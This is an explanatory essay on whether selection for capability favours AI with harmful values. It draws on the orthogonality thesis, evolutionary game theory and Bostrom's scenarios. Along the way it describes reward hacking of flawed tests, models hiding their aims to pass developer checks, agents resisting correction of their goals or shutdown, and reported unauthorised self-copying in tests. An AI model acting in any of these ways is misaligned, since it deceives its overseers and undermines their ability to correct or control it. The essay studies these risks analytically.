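# Whether Selection for Capability Favours AI with Harmful Values

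## The question and the terms it uses

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable through a kind of selection. They try many variations, measure the results, and keep or strengthen whatever did best. AI safety researchers disagree about how this affects the goals of the resulting systems. Selection for capability might give a system good values, give it bad ones, or leave its values undetermined. The arguments draw on evolutionary biology, philosophy, and experience with current systems. Researchers disagree partly because they use the words "selection" and "values" to mean different things.

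A program that plans the work of a small metal workshop might contain a model of the workshop (machines, prices, suppliers, delivery times), a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in that model, and a scoring rule that ranks the results. The best plan could be the one that delivers the most wheelchair frames to hospitals or, under a different scoring rule, the one that leaves the most tiny titanium cubes in a warehouse. Suppose a programmer improves the search so that it covers six weeks instead of one and finds that a second lathe would pay for itself within a month. The workshop then delivers more frames under the first rule, or fills the warehouse with cubes faster under the second. The improvement doesn't change the scoring rule or favour either one.

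The titanium cubes come from If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality*, a web supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, which compares a cube-making machine with a person who sells cubes to feed a family. The person needs every calculation the machine needs, but the machine's calculations drive its actions directly, without a further goal such as feeding a family. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal.

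The workshop planner's goal is a rule that anyone can read and replace, but a modern AI system built on a large neural network has no line of code that states its goal. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, so people have to infer its goals from what it does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the research site Alignment Forum, therefore uses "motivation" to mean only a way of predicting a system's decisions, without assuming that some part of the network corresponds to it.

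### Goals, skill and success

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some goal. It does not need feelings or awareness. The workshop planner counts as an agent once someone connects its plans to the machines.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a person who learns carpentry to build a table and a neighbour who learns it because the work is pleasant. Only the neighbour has carpentry as a final goal. In the workshop, buying the second lathe is an instrumental goal under both scoring rules. Bostrom calls this kind of overlap instrumental convergence, in which agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

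Instrumental competence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, whatever the end. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, and engineers who call a model more capable usually mean something close to it. The definition deliberately excludes good judgement about what to want, because including it would settle by definition whether skill brings good values with it.

Fitness is how much a system or behaviour spreads or survives relative to its rivals. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the word for the degree to which an AI system propagates, and observes that helpful and harmful traits can both raise it. High fitness is therefore poor evidence that a system is beneficial. A product can gain customers by being useful or by only appearing useful. The web browser Internet Explorer, one of Hendrycks's examples, spread partly because Microsoft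 kept users from removing it.

A proxy is the measurable quantity that people reward in place of what they want. Suppose a developer wants software that works and trains a coding model on a score that combines the number of tests its code passes with a rating from a second model. If one of the tests contains a mistake, a model that writes code to match the mistake will outscore a model that writes correct code. *The behavioral selection model* uses this set-up to show that the motivation a developer intended usually does not have the highest fitness, because every gap between the proxy and what the developer wants gives some other motivation an advantage.

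### Which values do harm

Four kinds of values recur in this debate. A benevolent agent has people's long-term good as its final goal. An obedient agent aims to do what the people in charge of it instruct. Some older discussions took benevolence as the target, but according to *The behavioral selection model*, developers today more often try to build systems that follow instructions. An obedient agent would carry out a foolish or cruel order that a benevolent agent would refuse, so the safety of obedience depends on who gives the orders.

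A hostile agent has harming people as one of its final goals, while an indifferent agent, like the planner that counts cubes, has a final goal that does not involve people. The serious arguments about dangerous machines rarely depend on hostility, although films about such machines mostly show it.

An agent can harm people out of indifference, without disliking them, because almost any goal uses resources that people also use. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computing hardware gives more decimals, so the agent has a reason to keep acquiring hardware, energy and raw materials, with no natural stopping point. It also has a reason to remove anything that might switch it off, which could include people, and their bodies and cities are made of matter it could use. It would cooperate with people only as long as cooperation produced more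 decimals than the alternatives. Teaching it ethics would not change this, since an agent can accurately predict what people consider right and still choose whatever yields more decimals.

The example also requires that the agent have enough power to take what it can use, and that its goal conflict with what people need. A pi calculator on a single laptop harms nobody. Bostrom also allows that someone might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare is the best way to get more decimals. He worries about relying on such an arrangement, because the agent would behave well only while those circumstances lasted.

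"Harmful values" are final goals that harm people when pursued competently, whether through hostility or indifference. "Misaligned" is a broader term for any agent that pursues something other than what its designers or users intended, and some misaligned agents are merely useless. For example, a planner that makes chair legs when its owner wanted table legs is misaligned, but the only damage is wasted wood.

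Hendrycks defines "selfish behaviour" by its effect, regardless of intent, as behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does this without malice when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. An AI that automates a job and puts people out of work is selfish in the same sense, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that such a system may not even be aware of what a human is. The definition is broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary automation, including systems that do exactly what their owners asked. An argument could therefore prove that selection favours selfish behaviour and still leave open whether it favours harmful values.

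### What does the selecting

A selection pressure is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some systems or behaviours more than others according to how they perform. Writers on AI apply the term to at least three processes, and the important difference between them is who sets the criterion for performance.

In training, a program runs a single model, computes a score, and slightly changes the numbers inside the model's network so that whatever contributed to a good score has more influence the next time. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes this as selection among the many patterns present in a network's random starting state, in which training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. This resembles evolution only in part, because there is one network rather than a population of competitors, and in this picture nothing creates new variation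 for another round. Results about breeding or wild populations therefore do not apply to training without further argument.

In training, developers set the selection criterion by writing the score. Training then selects for whatever behaviour scores well, even where the score is mistaken, and it selects only on behaviour. A coding model that exploits every flaw in its tests may have the high score itself as its goal. It may instead have long-term power as its goal, with a high score as the way to get released. Or it may have no goal, only a bundle of habits that happened to score well. The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that these possibilities can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards, so developers cannot distinguish them by the score.

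Choice means people selecting among finished or half-finished models. Developers test several versions and release some of them. Customers pay for one product and drop another, and rival companies imitate whatever sells. People set the criterion here too, but no one person sets all of it, and buyers may reward things they would not defend in public. Hendrycks imagines companies that replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law" because the second leaves an AI agent more options.

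The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this process to the domestication of animals. Breeders select strongly for traits they like, which can include docility and obedience. Even fierce competition between companies, they argue, differs from the blind selection that shapes wild animals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

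Developers' choices between models can work against what training favours. A model that pursues reward for its own sake may get the best training score, then fail a check in which developers offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. *The behavioral selection model* treats such checks as a real pressure towards the values developers intend, but notes that a model able to conceal its aims would pass them too. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a related worry about breeding: testers of very complex systems can judge only outward behaviour, so they are less likely to find rare, catastrophic failures. These problems weaken control over the selection criterion but do not remove it.

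Self-propagation is the process in which systems spread copies of themselves or design successors without people choosing which ones continue. Systems that are good at persisting and spreading become more common, and their usefulness to people matters only if it helps them do so. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library, make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. The distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no measure of when a particular system is close enough to evolving to warrant controls.

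One arrangement falls between choice and self-propagation. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models a world in which AI systems design their own descendants and humans decide how much computing power each design gets. Humans might base that decision on measured performance on a task or on their own judgement of the designs. As long as they can refuse to run a design, they are still choosing, but only among designs that AI systems produced.

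AI companies have moved some way in that direction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no system can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself. Jungco's *Anthropic Warning* reports that people still choose the research goals, judge the results and decide which systems go forward. Training and choice therefore account for nearly all the selection that today's commercial models undergo. Self-propagation is mainly a future possibility, but Müller and colleagues think it is near because AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests.

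### The claims in dispute

People who say that selection for capability favours dangerous AI may be asserting any of four things.

The weakest claim is that a highly capable agent with harmful values is possible. A single coherent example is enough to establish this, without a survey of actual AI systems. The general form of the possibility claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

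A claim that something is likely, unlike a claim that it is possible, is about what a process tends to produce. Any breeder could raise a large, clever dog that attacks children, but how often that happens depends on which puppies the breeder keeps. It will seldom happen if the breeder keeps only puppies that are gentle with children, and it will happen often if the breeder supplies illegal dog fights. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being practically easy to build. *If Anyone Builds It* also says explicitly that the orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals are easy or hard to instil. The same page predicts that training will tend to instil strange and unintended goals, but as a separate argument. A claim of likelihood also has to specify the process. Hendrycks's argument that competition will breed selfish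 AI concerns which AIs are chosen and, later, which propagate themselves. It could be right about both without settling what training does to a single model.

Persistence is the claim that an agent with harmful values would not correct them by itself. Suppose someone offers the cube-making planner a new scoring rule that counts wheelchair frames. If the planner evaluates the offer by its current rule, as it evaluates everything else, the change counts as a loss because it would mean fewer cubes. Bostrom gives this as a reason to expect agents to protect their final goals, but he lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make agreements with it. Persistence is independent of likelihood, since harmful values could be rare but very hard to correct, or common but easy to correct. The claim concerns only what the agent would do about its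 own goals, and its developers might still be able to retrain it or shut it down.

The last claim, observed correlation, is that more capable AI systems have in fact behaved worse than less capable ones. Only data on real systems can support it, and those data bear less directly on the other claims. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good values if an agent with harmful values would have behaved just as well. Worse behaviour may also have causes other than harmful values. More capable systems get longer tasks and wider access, so they have more chances to do damage, and some of that damage will come from error.

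## 1964 to 2013: when natural selection favours exploiters and when it favours cooperators

Evolutionary biology has the oldest exact theory of what selection favours. Much of it grew out of the puzzle of why organisms often help one another to their own detriment, when an individual that takes help and gives none should leave more offspring. Between 1964 and 2013, biologists and game theorists worked out several conditions under which helpers spread anyway, and others under which exploiters spread instead.

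### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had moved to London and taught himself genetics, published an equation that splits any evolutionary change into two parts:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, such as height, and Z is the population's average. ΔZ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, and W is average fitness. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the last term, which covers transmission, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E averages this over all parents, with more weight on those that leave more offspring. If offspring copy their parents exactly, this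 term is zero.

Suppose that 10% of a population are exploiters, and that they leave an average of 1.1 copies each while the others leave 1. Give each exploiter a z of 1 and everyone else a z of 0, so that Z is the exploiters' share. Average fitness is 1.01, and the covariance between fitness and z is 0.009. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise in Z of 0.0089, so the exploiters go from 10% to 10.9% of the population in one generation. At this rate of reproduction, they become a majority in the 24th generation.

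Now suppose the others catch 15% of the exploiters before they can reproduce. Those who escape still leave 1.1 copies each, but the average exploiter leaves only 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935. The covariance turns negative, and the exploiters' share falls to 9.4% in one generation and below 1% by the 36th. Exploiters spread only if the others catch fewer than one in eleven of them.

So selection increases a trait only to the extent that the trait is associated with leaving more copies. Damage that exploiters do to the population doesn't slow their spread unless it falls more heavily on them than on everyone else. If they foul a shared water supply and everyone leaves 20% fewer copies, exploiters leave 0.88 copies each and the others 0.8. The ratio is still 1.1, so the exploiters' share of the shrinking population keeps growing.

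In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a theorem about how natural selection changes average fitness when each type has a fixed fitness. Harris derives a version of it from the Price equation by using fitness itself as the trait. Average fitness then rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, and since a variance is never negative, average fitness never falls. With the uncaught exploiters, it rises from 1.01 to about 1.0109. The theorem doesn't apply to the fouled water supply, because fitness isn't fixed there. Even where it does apply, higher average fitness means more copies, which doesn't necessarily make anyone's life better.

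It also assumes exact copying. If a tenth of the exploiters' offspring turn out honest, the transmission term is −0.011, which more than cancels the covariance of 0.009, so exploiters become less common even though each leaves more offspring than an honest rival. Harris describes a related effect called "survival of the flattest". A very fit type whose slightly altered offspring mostly fail can lose to a less fit type whose altered offspring do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

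The Price equation is true of every population, which limits what it can explain. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) generated artificial data in which fitness rose with the square of a genetic score and had no separate linear effect, then applied the usual form of the equation, which assumes a linear relationship. The two sides of the equation were still equal, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 when the true one was 0. The equation can record that a trait was associated with fitness in one generation, but to know whether the same will hold in the next, a biologist needs a model of how the trait affects the number of offspring.

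### Helping relatives

The biologist William Hamilton published the first general model of helping behaviour in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). A gene that makes parents feed their young can spread because each offspring has a 50% chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton pointed out that a full sibling has the same chance, so a gene for feeding siblings can spread in the same way.

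Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c. The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit, b, is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is the fraction of the recipient's genes that are copies of the helper's through shared ancestry. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and effectively 0 for strangers. If a bird gives up enough food to raise one chick, and a relative raises three more chicks because of it, then c is 1 and b is 3. The gene spreads if the relative is a full sibling (rb = 1.5) but declines if it is a half-sibling (rb = 0.75).

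*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the rule from the Price equation by dividing an individual's fitness into the effect of its own genes and the effect of its companions' genes. A gene for helping directly reduces its carriers' fitness. But carriers who live among relatives also receive more help than non-carriers, because their companions are more likely to have the gene. If this extra help raises their fitness by more than helping lowers it, the covariance between the gene and fitness is positive, and counting only the direct effect would give the wrong sign.

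The same arithmetic applies to exploitation. A gene might make an animal steal food that gives it one extra offspring but leaves the victim with three fewer. That gene declines if the victims are full siblings, since half of three is more than one, but spreads if they are half-siblings or strangers. Hamilton concluded that selection tends to favour genes that make animals give to their closest relatives and take from their most distant ones. He expected generous behaviour to be most common in species whose members stay near their birthplace, and "uninhibited competition" in species that mix freely. Kin selection is also slower. A gene that gives an advantage to its carrier's siblings spreads half as fast as one that gives the same advantage to its carrier.

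Biologists still argue about how widely Hamilton's rule holds. Van Veelen quotes one position that it "almost never holds" and another that it is as general as natural selection. Both sides accept the simple version, where costs and benefits add up independently. If two animals hunting together catch far more than twice what one catches alone, the benefit of helping depends on what the partner does, and the rule needs an extra term. Van Veelen proposes a family of rules, from which a biologist picks the one whose assumptions fit the species.

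The relatedness in the formula need not come from family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" genes, which would give their carriers a recognisable mark and make them help anyone else who had it. Selection can favour helping when the benefits go mostly to other helpers, and even strangers can arrange that if they meet often enough.

### Meeting again

Game theorists study cooperation between strangers with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

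Repetition changes this, because players can respond to what their partner did before. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play repeated games against one another. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 strategies, many written by people who knew what had won the first, and tit for tat won again.

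Tit for Tat won without ever beating an opponent. Since it never defects first, it can only tie a match or lose narrowly. It won on total points because it scored close to 3 points per round with every program willing to cooperate, while aggressive programs did badly against each other. Axelrod credited its success to several properties, including that it retaliated at once and resumed cooperating as soon as the opponent did.

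In 1981, Axelrod and Hamilton showed how likely players must be to meet again for tit for tat to hold out against defectors. Let w be the chance that two players meet again after each round. Two tit-for-tat players can expect 3/(1 − w) points each. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round against tit for tat and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in all. Tit for tat does at least as well as this if w is 1/2 or more. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²) in all. Tit for tat holds out against this player too if w is at least 2/3. When w is 0.6, for example, the steady defector expects 6.5 points and the tit-for-tat players 7.5 each, but the alternating player expects 7.8.

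In Axelrod's second tournament the chance of another round was over 99%, which strongly favoured reciprocity. Defection wins where players rarely meet twice, or can't recognise each other when they do.

A population of defectors is also stable against a lone reciprocator. With w at 0.9, defectors expect 10 points from each other, while a single tit-for-tat player among them expects only 9 because it loses the first round to each of them. But two tit-for-tat players who meet expect 30, so reciprocators spread once more than one in 21 of their meetings are with each other. They could meet that often within families or any other group that keeps to itself.

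The tournaments made tit for tat famous, perhaps more than it deserved. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original program code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate reciprocator by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The entrants made for a friendly environment, cooperating 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance of error on each move, tit for tat dropped below tenth place. A single mistake can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other indefinitely, whereas Borufsen's program could break the cycle.

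They also ran a tournament with 272 strategies, including many that researchers had trained by computer. No original entry finished above 16th, and the winners cooperated with other strong programs while apparently exploiting weak ones. An earlier study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of environment. Repetition can make cooperation advantageous, but how much retaliation or forgiveness works best depends on the other players.

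### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Most researchers had assumed for thirty years that this was impossible. Press and Dyson considered only players who remember just the last round, since they showed that a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage. Such a player's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. By choosing these correctly, a player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof.

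An extortionate strategy uses this control to take a larger share of any points above the 1 per round that each player would get from mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the opponent's. One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and never after both defected. The opponent's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives the opponent 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. Any attempt to punish the extortioner also lowers the opponent's own score.

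As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's approaches 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears. According to Press and Dyson, an opponent that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score will give in, while one that understands that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse and accept a temporary loss in the hope of better terms. Tit for tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with an extortion factor of 1, so both players get the same score.

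Outscoring an opponent helps an extortioner less in a population, where it also has to play other extortioners. Two extortioners can each have three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero, so each averages 1 point per round. An extortioner also averages 1 point against tit for tat, which keeps the two scores equal. The average points per round in long games without mistakes are as follows.

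| Score of | against an extortioner | against a constant cooperator | against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (factor 3) | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Constant cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A constant cooperator surrounded by extortioners loses every match by 3.73 to 1.91. But the extortioners get only 1 from each other, so in any population of more than four, the lone cooperator averages more than they do and begins to spread. Constant cooperators can't drive extortioners out completely, because extortioners do well once there are plenty of cooperators to exploit. If only these two types exist, extortioners settle at four ninths of the population. A lone extortioner among tit-for-tat players, by contrast, gets 1 while they get 3 from each other.

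Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for strategies that could do better than any of these in an evolving population. They found a "generous" group that cooperates fully with cooperators and punishes defection only mildly. When play falls short of full cooperation, both players lose points, but the generous player loses more, so it never outscores its opponent. In a large population, a generous strategy from Press and Dyson's family is safe from replacement if the opponent loses at least about half as much as the generous player does. If a defector lowers a generous player's score by 1 point, the defector then scores at least half a point less than two generous players would each score together. In a population of three, the required fraction rises to 0.8, because outscoring the opponent matters more when there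 are few other players.

In simulations with 100 players, Stewart and Plotkin started each population with an extortionate strategy and let players copy those who scored better, while new variants occasionally appeared. When only zero-determinant strategies were allowed, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Extortioners did well only in very small populations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) had already shown that coercive strategies are unstable and evolve into less coercive ones.

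The result depends on extortioners having to play each other. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. For example, a host species can exploit the microbes that live inside it without its members having to extort each other. This limit on the result matters to the later dispute over whether these mechanisms would protect people from AI.

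Selection can also produce cooperation that is limited to a group. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated competition between pairs of 164 strategies and trained new ones to succeed in it. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that let them recognise copies of themselves. Such a strategy looks very cooperative in a population of its own copies, but this is little evidence of how it would treat other strategies.

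People don't necessarily behave like the simulated players either. The first laboratory test of extortion on human subjects seemed to refute Press and Dyson's prediction that opponents would give in. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) later reported an experiment with the opposite result.

### Competition and what makes life worth living

Cooperation spreads in all of these models because it gives a reproductive advantage, but many of the things people value may not give one. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers how competition might affect them, and he rejects the view that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. Evolution has produced minds that enjoy music and friendship, but the conditions that favoured those minds could change.

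Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong, both involving "uploads", human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. In one, uploads replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do particular jobs better. Each replacement makes commercial sense, but eventually no one conscious is left. Society might then be more complex and productive than ever, with no one in it whose welfare matters.

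In the other, the competitors stay conscious but lose their pleasures. Humour, dancing, art and play take time and resources. One explanation is that humans evolved them as displays, because a good dancer, for example, shows health and skill that are hard to fake. If future minds can inspect each other's abilities directly, these displays would no longer be useful but would still take time and resources. Those who spend all their time on dull, profitable work would then leave more copies of themselves than those who don't.

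Even a small disadvantage would be enough. Suppose 99% of a population spends 5% of its resources on such pleasures and leaves 5% fewer copies as a result. The other 1%, who spend nothing on them, become the majority in the 90th generation. This would take most of a century for animals that breed once a year, but a mind that can be copied like a file might have many generations in a year. The change requires no exploiters, since the hard workers needn't harm or deceive anyone and could all be reliable reciprocators.

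The argument assumes that the pleasures, on balance, put people at a competitive disadvantage. Friendship may help people find partners they can trust, and rest may make them work better, in which case selection could preserve both. Bostrom presents his scenarios only as possibilities and argues that nothing in the process of selection rules them out.

If this happens, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. People could try to stop the purely competitive types from arising, which would be difficult because one missed case could multiply. Or they could change what leads to success, so that the types worth preserving have the advantage. A government might tax those who give up everything for growth and use the money to support those who don't. Like catching 15% of the exploiters, this would affect how many copies the competitors leave, but not their abilities.

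One country can't do this by itself if others are free to outgrow it. Bostrom therefore argues that the remedy requires a "singleton", a single top-level decision-making authority that can prevent threats to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant machine, or a shared moral code with effective enforcement. It would not have to control everyday life, as long as it could step in when competition began to favour the wrong types. But a bad singleton could use the same power to favour the wrong types permanently, because no rival would be left to correct it.

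## 2008 to 2014: the argument that intelligence can serve any goal

In Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, minds that began as human lose what made life worth living through competition. An artificial mind might never have had human values at all. Between 2008 and 2014, Bostrom and a few others argued that it would not necessarily acquire them by becoming more intelligent. They could draw on a much older claim about what moves people to act.

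### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up what he owes only because he wants to pay the debt and carry on trading. Likewise, knowing that one thing leads to another has no influence on someone who cares about neither.

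Hume concluded that a desire can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. He allowed that people may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if the person who has it chooses means that won't work. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious will stop wanting it after learning that it tastes bad. But Hume held that without such a mistake, no desire is contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger.

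He also argued that this sounds wrong because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. A thoughtful person's decency could therefore look like a product of intelligence when the two merely occur together.

In *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Richard Holton contrasts Hume's view with that of Immanuel Kant, who thought that judging an action to be right could be enough to motivate it. Holton also notes that the Humean claim has grown over time, from saying that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to saying that a desire is always necessary. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, some rationalists accept that every intentional act needs a desire but hold that a belief can create one. For example, a person who comes to believe that giving $200 to Oxfam is a duty may start wanting to give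 it, without any earlier wish to do their duty. If that were true of every possible mind, a machine that learned enough about morality would begin to care about it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, once believed that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". As a teenager in 1996, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter-than-human machines design still smarter ones. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls thinking that intelligence obviously had a great deal to do with ethics, since nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee.

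By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth zero and no choice matters, so he could ignore that possibility. If life has a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. On this view, anyone who warned that the machine might wipe out humanity was claiming either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing was right. Yudkowsky later traced the error to an assumption he hadn't noticed. He had taken "should" to mean something that compels any mind that works it out, and thought people meant the same thing by "right".

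Bostrom challenged the assumption on a mailing list in December 1998. He expected a sufficiently intelligent being to recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it would act on this knowledge was a separate question, and he wanted designers to build in strong moral drives. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He replied that programmers might define their values badly, and that a machine that defined "human" too rigidly could keep people alive and screaming for ever. He preferred a machine that looked for correct answers. His worry about badly defined values was reasonable, but searching for correct answers avoids the problem only if finding them also makes the machine act on them.

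Yudkowsky gave up the old view in stages. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised in 2000 that people, probably including his institute's funder Brian Atkins, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He began working out how to build a fallback morality into an AI. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how this fallback let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, while keeping most of his plans.

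Yudkowsky broke with his earlier view while working on a science fiction story that he never finished. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that the story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. Human intelligence, natural selection and this imaginary effect all narrowed the future to a small part of what was possible, and he called anything that did so an optimization process. An artificial one could combine a model that linked actions to outcomes with a utility function that scored those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the future somewhere else. Yudkowsky then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the space it could reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

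### Bostrom's thesis

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording, that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". This means that on a graph of intelligence against goals, almost every point represents an agent that could exist.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out a few combinations of intelligence and goals, but they don't rule out a brilliant agent with a simple and worthless goal.

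The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean only instrumental competence, or instrumental rationality. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, although once Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, carefully compares surgeons and prices before booking a painful operation for a Tuesday.

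Bostrom treats moral knowledge in the same way. There might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. But if understanding them takes some ability beyond planning and prediction, an agent could be superb at planning without having that ability. This protects the thesis but leaves open whether the processes that produce good planners also tend to produce the other ability, as some moral realists expect.

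Hume's theory would support the thesis by ruling out beliefs that motivate by themselves, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It could believe that making paperclips is wrong, feel some reluctance, and make them anyway.
- The agent might never acquire those beliefs, however intelligent it became.
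- Someone might build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and that could still pursue any given goal.

One argument is that an AI's other desires could outweigh its moral beliefs. A critic could reply that fully understanding morality weakens every competing desire. Another argument is that an intelligent AI could have no moral beliefs at all. A machine that predicts people well would have to know what they consider right, but it could know this without agreeing with them, just as an anthropologist can know exactly what a community considers sinful without believing that any of it is sinful.

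### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong gave the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, conceded that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient can't remain highly efficient, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't function at all. He therefore defended a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided it isn't so complex that it cripples the agent and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

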